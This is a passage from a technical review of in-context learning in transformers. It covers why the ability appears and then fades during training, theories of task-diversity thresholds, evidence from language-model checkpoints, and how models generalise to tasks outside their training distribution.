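The flipped-label test in the last row is the most useful for following the change, because the two main strategies give different answers on it. Early in training, the network mostly gave the label from the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted toward the label from training. By the end, the network always gave the label from training.

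At that stage, the network chose the right label 98.7% of the time when the label was in the context beside another character. When the label was absent, it picked the right one from all 12,800 labels only 0.08% of the time, even after a run 16 times as long. Guessing would be right 0.008% of the time, so the network had learned almost nothing it could use without the context.

This complicates the usual division between in-context and in-weights learning. The network could no longer learn a new pairing from its context, but it still needed that context, and testing it only on sequences like those in training would not have revealed the change.

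### The first layer changes and the second stays

In-context learning in this network used ordinary induction heads. First-layer heads attended from each label to the image before it and copied information about that image, which second-layer heads used to find the right label for the query.

Under the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads did almost the same job, but the first-layer heads now attended from each label to itself instead of to the image before it. The researchers believe that these first-layer heads had learned to turn a label into a stored representation of the character that went with it in training. The second layer could then match the query against this representation, just as it had matched it against the image. They could not verify this directly.

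Singh and colleagues found causal evidence that the second layer stayed the same. They took networks from many points in training and replaced each one's second layer and output weights with those from the end of the run. Except in the earliest phase, this hardly changed the networks' behaviour. A second layer from the period of the hybrid strategy could therefore still do in-context learning when it received input from an earlier first layer. When Singh and colleagues instead froze the first layer at one point in training and updated only the rest, the strategy stopped changing.

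### Why the ability appears before it fades

In-context learning may appear first, even though the hybrid eventually fits the training data better, because the two strategies share a second layer. Singh and colleagues trained the same network on data with labels that changed from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could work. The network plateaued and learned very slowly. When they gave it a finished second layer from the ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, it learned quickly. In-context learning thus emerged more easily on data that also allowed another strategy.

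That second layer came from a network that had once done in-context learning, which might have shaped the layer. So the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve, and took its second layer from different points in training. Only layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences made in-context learning possible. Once the hybrid had fully formed, switching the network to the ordinary data no longer produced any in-context learning.

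In-context learning therefore appears only if the hybrid develops slowly enough. This agrees with Reddy's account of a race between two solutions, except that Reddy treated them as independent, while here the slower one helps the faster one to start. The researchers call this "coopetition", a business term for rivals that also cooperate.

They summarise the process in a small mathematical model, in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors to minimise

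(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ forms every product of one entry from each vector. The vector a represents the first layer's role in the in-context strategy, d represents its role in the hybrid strategy, and b and c represent the parts that both strategies share. In the simulations, d was slower to learn because it had 160 entries, while a had 20.

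Because the two errors are multiplied, learning a, b and c removes most of the loss. But if μ is above zero, a small loss remains until d is learned too, so d keeps growing. The last term, with strength α, raises the loss when a and d are both large, so a falls back towards zero as d grows. This rise and fall resembles that of in-context learning. If μ is zero, learning d can't reduce the loss further once the in-context solution is perfect, so in-context learning stays.

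### Training data that makes in-context learning last

The model includes the small disadvantage of the in-context strategy as a number, μ, but not its cause. Singh and colleagues suspected that the cause is variation between drawings of the same character. The hybrid compares the query with a fixed label, while in-context learning compares it with whichever drawing of the character is in the context.

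They removed this disadvantage by using the same drawing in the context and as the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the dataset, so memorising its label was no harder than before. With this change, in-context learning emerged and persisted. The change also worked in a 12-layer transformer like the one used in 2023, but the evidence there is weaker because the comparison run ended before in-context learning had completely faded.

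Chan and colleagues found that variation within a class helps in-context learning appear, but this result shows that variation between the context and the query can make it disappear. The successful data varied across sequences but had an exact match within each one. Text often has this property because a repeated word usually consists of the same tokens.

Results from very small networks may not hold even for slightly different ones. With perceptrons added to the two-layer network and only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and later came back.

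Fading also occurs on data without labels. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes networks that learn to predict random sequences of states. They first estimate the probabilities from the context and later use stored ones. The regression models with few tasks made the same move from the general predictor to the specialised one. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* explains this kind of fading without competing circuits, treating the general solution as a rough early version of the memorising one.

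### Do language models lose the ability too?

Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than would make the most efficient use of training compute. Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that this could gradually erode in-context learning. They also gave reasons why nobody had yet reported such fading in language models. Language has a large vocabulary with a Zipfian distribution, and both properties delayed fading in their experiments. Another likely reason is that a model can't predict everything in a text from memory. For example, it can learn the name of a new character in a story only from the story itself, so using the context continues to lower its loss.

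Researchers can look for fading in models whose developers have published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models, open language models of up to 12 billion parameters. Some tasks used random sequences of tokens, which the models could not have memorised. The ability to continue a repeated string appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. By the end of training, at step 143,000, every model with at least 410 million parameters could do this with over 90% accuracy. The models kept getting better at translating single words from examples until late in training. Accuracy fluctuated on a harder task, in which the prompt swapped the capitals of two countries and the model had to answer accordingly.

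In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared checkpoints of Pythia and five other models with two to seven billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. With correctly labelled examples, accuracy was highest at the end of training. They also used random labels to test whether a model recognises a familiar task, and arbitrary symbols as labels to test whether it can learn what the labels mean from the examples. The two scores often moved in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, and they conclude that the abilities compete. But two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The results look more like fluctuation than a steady loss of in-context learning.

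The evidence on long training is limited, however. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) notes that Pythia was trained on only about 10% as many tokens as OLMo, another open model, and may have stopped before reaching a stable state. Wang and colleagues included OLMo and two models trained on more than a trillion tokens, but with only 17 checkpoints each. None of these studies kept training a language model a hundred times longer, as the Omniglot experiment did with its model.

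### Tokens without a learned meaning

The clearest decline in language models is in a narrower ability, which *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) calls structural in-context learning. This is the ability to use a token correctly from its position in the text alone. The paper tests this ability by replacing the token's embedding, the vector the model has learned for it, with a random one.

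The researchers first examined checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. They used sentences such as "The dog is happy" and trained a small classifier to identify the noun and the adjective from the model's activations. When random embeddings replaced both words, the classifier's accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. When the researchers swapped real words, as in "The happy is dog", later checkpoints increasingly represented each word according to its usual part of speech instead of its position. This resembles the flipped-label test, with memorized information gradually overriding the context.

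Pythia-1.4B had to complete syllogisms of the form "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are …". The score compared the probability of the right answer, Z, with that of Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving during training until it was nearly perfect, but when X was given a random embedding, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance. The model may still have been using its context after that decline, because Y had followed "all X are" earlier in the prompt, and a model that copied it would also score below chance.

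L2 regularisation, which had preserved ordinary in-context learning in the Omniglot models, did not preserve structural in-context learning in Anand and colleagues' small models. Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps did preserve it, but also kept the models from memorising useful facts about words. Stopping the resets after the early part of training let the models memorise these facts and keep structural in-context learning. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 for 2,000 steps, replacing about one token in ten with a random embedding. Its accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters stayed at about 92 to 93%.

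This loss probably has limited practical importance, because it mainly affects tokens that the model has rarely or never seen. A language model's tokenizer splits an invented word such as "zorp" into familiar pieces, all with trained embeddings. Niu and colleagues found that Pythia copied the rarer tokens in its vocabulary less accurately than common ones, but the gap stopped changing after about 20,000 steps.

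### Memory against the prompt

Some tasks require a model to follow its prompt even when the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised, for example by using a symbol in a new sense. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that a large Anthropic model first improved on several of these tasks, including one called Redefine, and then got worse as training continued. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) reports that the two largest Pythia models also seemed to get worse on Redefine, but the effect of training across all model sizes was not statistically significant. A lower score on these tasks may mean only that the model's memory has become stronger, since the model might still learn from prompts that don't contradict what it has memorised.

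A mechanism can also fade while the ability remains. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* found that many function-vector heads in language models had started out as induction heads, and that none had changed in the other direction. Measuring only how well those heads matched repeated tokens would have shown a decline, even though the heads had taken on a role that matters more for few-shot tasks.

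Repeated training data may be a more direct risk, because a model can memorise it, as it could the Omniglot drawings. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) found that small attention-only language models trained on repeated text were worse at copying names from earlier in a passage. For instance, they had trouble predicting "Dursleys" after "Dursley". The paper compared models trained on different data, so this result does not show a single model losing the ability over time.

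Longer training contexts seem to make models rely more on context and less on memory. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained language models of up to 750 million parameters on ten billion tokens from books, with context windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on questions that the models had to answer from memory peaked with windows of about 2,048 tokens and fell with longer ones. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned larger models with relevant documents in the context. These models did better when a prompt contained helpful documents, but worse when it contained misleading documents or none. The first experiment used the same number of training tokens for every window length, so it doesn't show whether long contexts would still have this effect after much more training.

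## Can one theory explain both the threshold and the fading?

The threshold depends on how many tasks a model trains on, and the fading depends on how long it trains. In both cases, the model's answers shift between those of the specialised predictor and those of the general one. A theory of both effects must predict which of the two a network will resemble for any number of tasks and length of training.

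### Four algorithms in one network

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied both the threshold and the fading in two-layer transformers. They trained the models on sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, most of them with ten states.

A network can use such a sequence in four ways. It can count how often each state occurs, or how often each state follows each other state. It can then use either kind of count to find the training chains that match best (a specialised method) or to predict directly (a general method).

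The researchers used two tests to see which method a network relied on. In the first, they shuffled the context, which destroys the information about which state follows which but keeps the frequencies, so it harms only a network that counts pairs. In the second, they gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random chains, as they would be if it relied on stored chains.

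A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. With 64 training chains, most of the weight moved from single-state frequencies to pair counts, then began to shift towards the stored chains after about 1,000 steps. Park and colleagues fitted these weights using only training chains, but the weights also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and then rise. On this account, fading happens because the weight gradually moves to the stored chains, which give a lower training loss.

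However, the researchers refitted the weights at every checkpoint, so the fits describe the change in detail but do not give a rule for when it should happen.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose such a rule. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference, with the specialised and general predictors as the two hypotheses. A lower loss on the training data counts as evidence for a predictor, and simplicity gives it a higher prior. After n training steps, the log odds in favour of the specialised predictor are

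η = γ n^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (C_S^β − C_G^β)

ΔL is how much lower the specialised predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the general predictor's. C_S and C_G are the complexities of the specialised and general predictors. The network's output should then be a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the specialised one.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data with several compression programs and took the smallest file. The specialised predictor's file includes all the training tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks.

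Early in training, n is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network resembles the simpler, general predictor. The loss term grows with n and eventually outweighs the complexity term. The network then specialises, and its general behaviour fades. With more tasks, the complexity term is larger, so this change comes later. If training stops at a fixed point, models trained on few tasks will already have specialised and models trained on many will not, which looks like a threshold.

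Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings.

| Setting | Specialised predictor | General predictor | Match with transformers' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns with several types of ball | Compares the counts with stored urns | Adds one to each count | Rank correlation 0.97 |
| Linear regression | Averages stored vectors | Ridge regression | R² 0.97 |
| Items with one of two labels | Recalls the stored label | Copies the label of a similar item in the context | Agreement 0.92 |

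These figures are averages over 72 combinations of setting, context length, dimension and network width, each with 11 training runs. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the two predictors have equal weight:

n\* = [log 2 · (C_S^β − C_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks increase the complexity gap, and they can also shrink ΔL, because a long list of tasks makes the specialised predictor behave more like the general one. The exponent is greater than 1; if α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio in the brackets would quadruple the time. The formula therefore predicts that the time to fading grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the urn experiments matched this prediction. In the last two cases the networks specialised more slowly than predicted. If ΔL gets close enough to zero, n\* can approach infinity, and the general predictor would persist through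 any practical amount of training.

The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformers' own outputs. The formula uses only three constants for 11 runs, and it also predicted combinations of tasks and training steps left out of the fit. But it cannot predict the time to fading for a new kind of network or data until someone has trained some of those networks and measured the constants. In networks with wider perceptrons, the fitted β was smaller, so complexity counted for less and the networks memorised more. The theory can fit this result but does not explain it. The measure of complexity also failed in three of the classification conditions, where the researchers had to multiply the size of the general predictor's file by five to get a good fit.

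*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar trade-off for the regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, it starts from a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Its measure of complexity depends on the network's architecture. That measure is arguably more realistic than the size of a compressed file, but it is hard to calculate for an idealised predictor, so the paper compared its theory with experiments only qualitatively.

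### Deriving the scales from the data

Cagnetta and Christensen set out to calculate the change from the data alone in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (October 2026). Their data comes from urns with many colours, which they describe as text. Each of the D topics is a list of probabilities for K words, and each of the N documents in the corpus consists of T words drawn independently from one topic. For a document on a new topic, the best prediction is again the add-one rule, which after t words gives a word the probability (its count + 1)/(t + K).

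To specialise, a learner has to estimate the word probabilities of all D topics. Each topic has K − 1 free probabilities, since the last one follows from the rest. The corpus has about N/D documents per topic, or NT/D words. Estimating K − 1 probabilities from m words adds about (K − 1)/(2m) nats to the loss per word, a classical result in statistics. Putting in m = NT/D gives

excess loss = D(K − 1)/(2NT)

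This is the excess over a specialised predictor that knows the topics exactly. Cagnetta and Christensen prove that the best possible learner follows this law as N becomes large.

The general rule needs less data because it is the same for every topic. It turns K counts into K probabilities. A learner searching for it among all linear rules of this form would have about K² numbers to estimate, at a cost of K²/(2NT). The rule becomes worth using when this cost falls below G, the loss it saves compared with giving every word the probability 1/K. That happens at about

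N = K²/(2TG)

documents, whatever the number of topics. The simpler solution appears first here because it has fewer numbers to estimate. Wurgaft and colleagues had to assume a preference for simplicity.

With K = 32 words, D = 512 topics and T = 128 tokens per document, there are roughly DK = 16,384 probabilities to estimate, and 128 documents contain that many tokens. At least three quarters of the topics have not occurred by then, so a model cannot yet have specialised in all of them. The formula for the excess doesn't apply this early either. It gives 0.48 nats, more than the 0.41 nats that perfect knowledge of the topic would save over uniform guessing.

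With 1,280 documents, the excess is 512 × 31/(2 × 1,280 × 128), or about 0.05 nats per token. This is still approximate, because each topic has only 2.5 documents on average.

G is about 0.23 here, so the general rule becomes learnable at about 17 documents. Between roughly 17 and 128 documents, a model should treat familiar and new topics alike. Doubling the number of topics would extend this range to 256 documents, but its start would stay the same. With fewer than about 70 topics, there is no such range, because a model would have enough data to specialise before it had enough to learn the general rule. The theory therefore predicts both a task diversity threshold and fading.

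Transformers with a single block (one attention layer and one perceptron) followed these predictions closely. In the case just described, the loss at first fell on both familiar and new topics, then rose on new topics while it kept falling on familiar ones. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss on familiar topics against NT/(DK), the number of tokens per parameter, the curves for many values of K and D coincided and fell at the predicted rate. The loss on new topics began to fall at a point that did not depend on D and rose again when NT reached about DK. Unlike the loss-complexity formula, the theory has no constants fitted to the networks.

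However, they chose the network's width, batch size, learning rate and training time separately for each setting, and data with more topics needed wider networks. Choosing them separately makes sense for a theory about data, because it keeps the network from being the limiting factor. But it doesn't show what happens to a network of fixed size as the number of topics grows.

The fading also differs slightly between the two studies. Singh and colleagues followed one model through a long run on a fixed set of drawings. Cagnetta and Christensen compared models trained on corpora of different sizes, each taken at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on familiar topics. They leave what happens during a single training run as an open problem.

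### A matter of speed

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains the threshold as a race between two solutions, as Reddy had done for the Omniglot results. In its simplified version of the Omniglot task, each item was a random vector with one of two permanent labels. The context contained 100 labelled items, one of them identical to the query. The network, one attention layer followed by a perceptron, memorised the labels when there were far fewer than 10,000 different items and learned to look up the label in the context when there were far more.

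To explain this, they analysed a simplified network in which the perceptron memorises, attention looks up the label, and the two outputs are added. Let b be the strength with which attention favours the matching item, w the weight given to the label it retrieves, and L the number of items in the context. Early in training,

dw/dt = (c/L)(eᵇ − c₂w) and db/dt = (c/L) w eᵇ

where c is the average probability that the perceptron gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. At the start c is about 1/2. As the perceptron memorises labels, c falls, and both equations slow down. If it gets close to zero before b and w have grown, the network never learns to use the context.

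The time needed to learn the lookup is proportional to the context length, L. In separate experiments on perceptrons trained on their own, the time to memorise M items grew as M^0.7. The threshold is the M at which the two times are equal, so it should grow as L^(1/0.7), or about L^1.43. The measured exponent in the full network was 1.41, which means that doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. This match strongly supports the theory, because the predicted exponent was not fitted to the full network.

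The perceptron could memorise every dataset tested, up to 50,000 items, so a lack of capacity did not cause this threshold. Near the threshold, chance decided whether a network learned the lookup. Among about 250 runs that differed only in their random seed, networks either learned it fairly early or never did.

In this model, in-context learning fades only if there is a penalty on large values of w. Once the lookup works, little loss is left, so memorising becomes very slow, but it continues. Without the penalty, w also keeps growing and the lookup survives. With it, the lookup needs some remaining loss to sustain it, and w shrinks to zero once the perceptron has memorised enough. However, Singh and colleagues had found that a moderate penalty on all the weights preserved in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty affects several circuits at once, in ways that are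 difficult to separate. Its effect probably depends on whether it penalises the lookup or memorisation more.

### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson and colleagues returned to the Markov chains and traced the circuits behind the specialised and general solutions. They cut one connection at a time in a trained two-layer transformer and measured how much its predictions changed.

The general solution used an induction head, which here averaged the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

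The specialised solution used what the researchers call a task recognition head. The first layer turned each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second layer's attention averaged these vectors over the whole sequence. This average, the task vector, identified the chain, and the last perceptron combined it with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the task vector from a sequence of chain B while the network was reading chain A, the network predicted according to chain B.

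These circuits produced two thresholds. The lower one, at about 94 chains, came from a race like the one Nguyen and Reddy describe. The induction head took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising took longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this race with two interventions. First, they slowed the learning of the attention to the previous state, which the induction head needs, and the threshold roughly doubled. This did not change what the network could represent, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the shift. Second, they helped the network memorise by giving the last perceptron the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose tenfold.

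The general solution appeared above 94 chains but did not always last. A network's training loss can fall below the general predictor's only if the network has stored chains. The time until this happened grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − number of chains)², so halving the distance to 7,000 quadrupled that time. The researchers infer an upper threshold near 7,000 chains, beyond which the general solution would last indefinitely. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, since no training run can show that the solution would last indefinitely.

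The upper threshold seems to reflect a limit on what the network can store. In a simplified version of the task recognition head, the threshold rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a point. Removing one hidden layer from the last perceptron lowered the threshold tenfold. Turning a task vector back into the right probabilities is apparently harder for the network than telling the chains apart.

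### Is fading inevitable?

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning must fade as the corpus grows, unless a limit on the model's parameters or training keeps the model in the earlier phase. With a fixed set of topics, the specialised predictor has the lowest loss, and enough data reveals every topic. But Raventós and colleagues found that above 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ regression tasks, more training brought their models closer to the general predictor, and the threshold did not move.

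Wurgaft and colleagues say that some of their own regression runs refute that finding. With 256 or 512 training vectors, their transformers moved closer to ridge regression throughout 100,000 steps, but they moved towards the specialised predictor even faster. The researchers are right that measuring only the distance to ridge regression, as they say the earlier study did, would miss this. However, 512 tasks is far below 2¹⁴, and the labels had only an eighth of the earlier study's noise, so these runs do not show a model from above the original threshold losing its ability. The claim that such models would eventually lose it too is an extrapolation.

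A shortage of data does not explain the earlier result. With 2¹⁵ vectors, the training run supplied about two billion labelled examples, or 7,800 for each number that a specialised model would have to store. The topic-model theory was not derived for regression, but by the same kind of counting, an ideal learner would have specialised long before training ended. Something about the networks or their training must have prevented this, and the 2026 conclusion allows for that possibility with the word "unless".

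One possible explanation is the network's limited capacity. If 2¹⁵ vectors are more than the network can store and retrieve, that number would be above an upper threshold like the one Gibson and colleagues propose, and longer training would make no difference. Some evidence on network size fits this explanation. Larger models had higher thresholds in some of the regression experiments, and when Park and colleagues made their network four times wider, it needed 16 times as many chains before the general method appeared. But they attribute this increase to wider networks memorising faster.

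The other possible explanation is that training was too short. Once a network has learned the general rule, memorising can reduce its loss only slightly, and with many tasks ΔL may be tiny. The models would then still be specialising, but too slowly to notice before the learning rate reached zero. Training a network of the same size on 2¹⁵ tasks for far longer, without letting the learning rate fall to zero, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the models then began to specialise, capacity could not have been what stopped them earlier. If they did not, the run might still have been too short, and wider networks would be the better test.

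Even when a model specialises, it may lose little. Cagnetta and Christensen show that for any given context, the specialised predictor approaches the add-one rule as the number of topics increases, because a long enough list of topics will contain one close to any new topic. Longer contexts require a longer list because they identify the topic more precisely.

Their conclusion also depends on holding D fixed while N grows. If new topics keep appearing as a corpus expands, so that D rises in proportion to N, the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, and a model may never have enough data to specialise.

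## What happens when the context shows a kind of task absent from training?

A model that has learned ridge regression, the general solution to linear regression, can fit any new linear function from examples. But ridge regression fits a linear function to any data, even data from a curve. Studying the competition between specialised and general solutions therefore does not show what a model does when the examples follow a kind of rule absent from its training.

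### Choosing between familiar families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. Their main model had 9.5 million parameters and was trained on about a billion sequences. In one mixture, half the sequences came from dense linear functions, with 20 non-zero coefficients, and half from sparse ones, with two. No sequence included a label for its family.

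The researchers gave the mixed model 16 examples, too few to determine 20 coefficients exactly. On both dense and sparse functions, it was about as accurate as a model trained only on that family. Each single-family model did badly on the other family. The mixed model could therefore identify from the examples which family applied. A much smaller model, with 0.2 million parameters, was worse at this.

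Functions with three to seven non-zero coefficients belong to neither training family. On these, the mixed model's predictions fell between those of the two single-family models. This is weak evidence that the model can blend families to handle a new one, because Bayes' rule also gives an average of two predictions when it is unclear from the examples which family applies.

For a clearer test, the researchers switched to functions of a single number x and trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves. It predicted both well. They then gave it examples from weighted sums of the two, such as 0.5x + 0.5 cos(2πx). Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated the sum, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and bore little relation to the examples. By contrast, a model trained only on lines found roughly the line of best fit.

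Another test used only one family of functions, waves whose random frequencies averaged 1 in training. At most about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately unusual frequencies, but its predictions failed at the extremes.

This second failure differs from the first because extreme frequencies had a small but non-zero probability in training, so an ideal Bayesian predictor would recognise them after enough noiseless examples. The network probably never learned to, because errors on 100 sequences in a billion hardly affect the training loss. A task can therefore be in the training distribution but too rare for the model to learn it.

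Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any broad ability of transformers to generalise. Their evidence comes from models that read and predict plain numbers. When they tried the one-variable experiments with numbers converted into tokens, as in a language model, they could not get the training loss to fall much.

### Fitting a familiar function to unfamiliar data

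Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, compared transformers with ordinary fitted models to study what the transformers were computing, which erratic predictions do not show. They trained each transformer on one family of functions (linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks, all with 20 inputs) and tested it on all three. For comparison, they fitted a standard model from each family to the same examples by gradient descent.

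Given enough examples from an unfamiliar function family, a transformer's error approached that of the standard model for the family it was trained on. For instance, a transformer trained on linear functions and shown a quadratic one did about as well as a linear model fitted to the same points. Its error also rose sharply at around 20 examples, as linear regression's is known to do when there are as many examples as coefficients and the fitted model passes through every point. Because this spike is unusual, it is better evidence of a common method than a similar average error would be.

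These transformers still learned from their context, since they found a good linear fit to data they had never seen. But they kept using linear rules, the kind they had been trained on.

How well a model handles an unfamiliar kind of function depends on how closely the functions in its training can approximate the new one. Linear functions approximate quadratic ones poorly, but neural networks can approximate a great many functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that a model trained on functions computed by small neural networks kept improving on linear functions as it received more examples, probably because such networks can imitate a linear function locally. A model trained on a rich enough family of functions might therefore do well on many rules absent from its training, without learning any new form of rule.

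Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three families and tested it on four new ones, including cubic functions and networks with a different activation function. Its error was close to that of whichever single-family transformer did best on the new family. To explain this, they analysed a predictor trained on several clusters of linear tasks. For two clusters A and B, the examples in the prompt change the relative weight as follows:

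new weight ratio (A to B) = old ratio × exp(Ψ_input + Ψ_error)

With many examples, Ψ_input is positive if A's training inputs resemble the inputs in the prompt more closely than B's do. Ψ_error is positive if A's rule makes smaller errors on the examples than B's does. Because the two terms add, a cluster whose training inputs resemble those in the prompt can keep some of its weight even when its rule fits worse.

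Selection of this kind does not explain every result. Wu and colleagues' classification transformer made some progress on a type of problem where the algorithms for its training types did no better than chance. The idea that a model falls back on the nearest familiar function probably describes regression models trained on a few clean function families well, and models with more varied training less accurately.

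### New labels for a familiar distinction

Wang and colleagues argue that learning invented labels such as "zorp" and "quil" from a prompt is closer to attaching new names to a distinction the model already knows than to learning an entirely new task.

The task used to test this had two parts. Each sequence had a new linear rule, which sorted the inputs into classes, and a new random offset, which determined which vector from a long list labeled each class. To answer, a model had to infer the rule, find an example in the same class as the query and copy its label.

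Models trained with a wider range of offsets were better at using labels they had never seen. The researchers then kept the labels but sorted the inputs by a quadratic rule instead of a linear one. The wider range of offsets no longer helped, even though the right label was usually still in the context. The models had learned to copy any label but could sort inputs only by the form of rule they had trained on.

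If language models work in the same way, a model can learn to label animals "zorp" because it already separates animals from foods. A similar test on the language model Llama-3-8B gave a similar result. The model had to learn a random linear rule for sorting token vectors into ten classes, and its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, although a small transformer trained on that task could do it.

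### From part of a sphere to the whole

Goddard and colleagues found a case in which models did generalize to tasks well outside the region their training tasks came from. Each linear task had a ten-entry vector w of length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap around a fixed direction v. A cap extending 90° from v covers half the sphere, and one extending 180° covers all of it.

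The researchers trained 12 models on caps from 15° to 180° wide, measured from v to the edge, with a new vector from the cap for every sequence. They tested each model on tasks at increasing angles from v, with about 50 examples per prompt. Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well on all tasks, even those pointing almost directly away from v. When the labels contained noise with a variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

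The angle of the cap seems to matter more than the share of tasks it covers. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the model has to extend what it learned to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions the same cap contains just 75%, but the change still came at about 120°. Transformers with two, three and ten layers also changed at about the same angle.

With few examples, the narrow-cap models beat least squares on tasks inside the cap because they had learned roughly which direction w had to point. Models above the threshold performed much like least squares and had lost most of this advantage.

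In a larger experiment, Goddard and colleagues varied both the width of the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With four runs of each combination, this took 480 models. They counted an error as low if it was under 1% of the largest error possible, and found three phases:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | High error | High error |
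| Many, from a narrow cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

Raventós and colleagues, and others, measured thresholds in the number of tasks for moving from the first row to the second. Reaching the third row also requires the tasks to be spread widely enough. Within the range tested, adding more tasks from a narrow cap did not make up for its narrowness, and a few tasks scattered over a wide cap were too sparse even for new tasks within it.

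### Why the training prior cannot explain this

A Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training distribution could not have done what the wide-cap models did. It gives every vector outside the cap a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so its estimate of w is a weighted average of vectors inside the cap.

This estimate must lie in the cap's convex hull, the solid region made up of all averages of points in the cap. Goddard and colleagues state that it must lie in the cap itself, but an average of points on a curved surface can lie beneath the surface. Their conclusion still holds. In a 120° cap, for example, every vector has a component along the cap's centre, v, of at least cos 120° = −0.5, and so does every average of these vectors. If the task is w = −v, which points directly away from the centre, the estimate can therefore get no closer to it than −0.5v.

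For these inputs, the expected squared error equals the squared distance between the estimated vector and the true one. The Bayesian predictor's error is therefore at least 0.5² = 0.25 however many examples it is given, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Without noise, no vector in the cap fits the examples, so Bayes' rule gives no answer. The transformers above the threshold had no such minimum, since their error was about the same at every angle.

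This resembles the earlier finding that models trained on many regression tasks do not settle on the predictor with the lowest training loss. Least squares does not depend on the cap, so a network that computes something like it will work on the whole sphere. A wide cap probably favours this method because accounting for the cap's edges then reduces training loss only slightly. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce their models' behaviour.

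The result widens the range of tasks a model can learn within a family it trained on, but doesn't extend to new families. Every test task was still linear, and a method that solves linear regression for one vector can in principle solve it for any other. Goddard and colleagues saw similar thresholds in a classification problem, at about 135°, and with small nonlinear networks as tasks, at about 60° or 135° depending on how they drew the networks' parameters. But in each case the training and test tasks had the same form, so the experiments didn't test anything like the line plus a wave.

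Even among linear functions, some shifts are harder than others. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed on task vectors at right angles to all those in training. Even a narrow cap contains vectors that vary in all ten dimensions, whereas a model trained only on vectors in a flat subspace never has to use the information in its context about the other directions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* studies tasks built from such subspaces. It proves, for a simplified model, that sufficiently diverse training can extend in-context learning to regions where the training distribution has zero probability, and reports the same effect in GPT-2-style transformers.

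### What distance from the training tasks costs

Training tasks may also cover the test tasks unevenly. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* derives an exact formula for how much this matters to a single layer of linear attention. Training and test vectors come from two bell curves that may favour different directions. In the limit of many dimensions d, the error on the test tasks is

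E = E₀ + (1/d) Σᵢ tᵢ κᵢ

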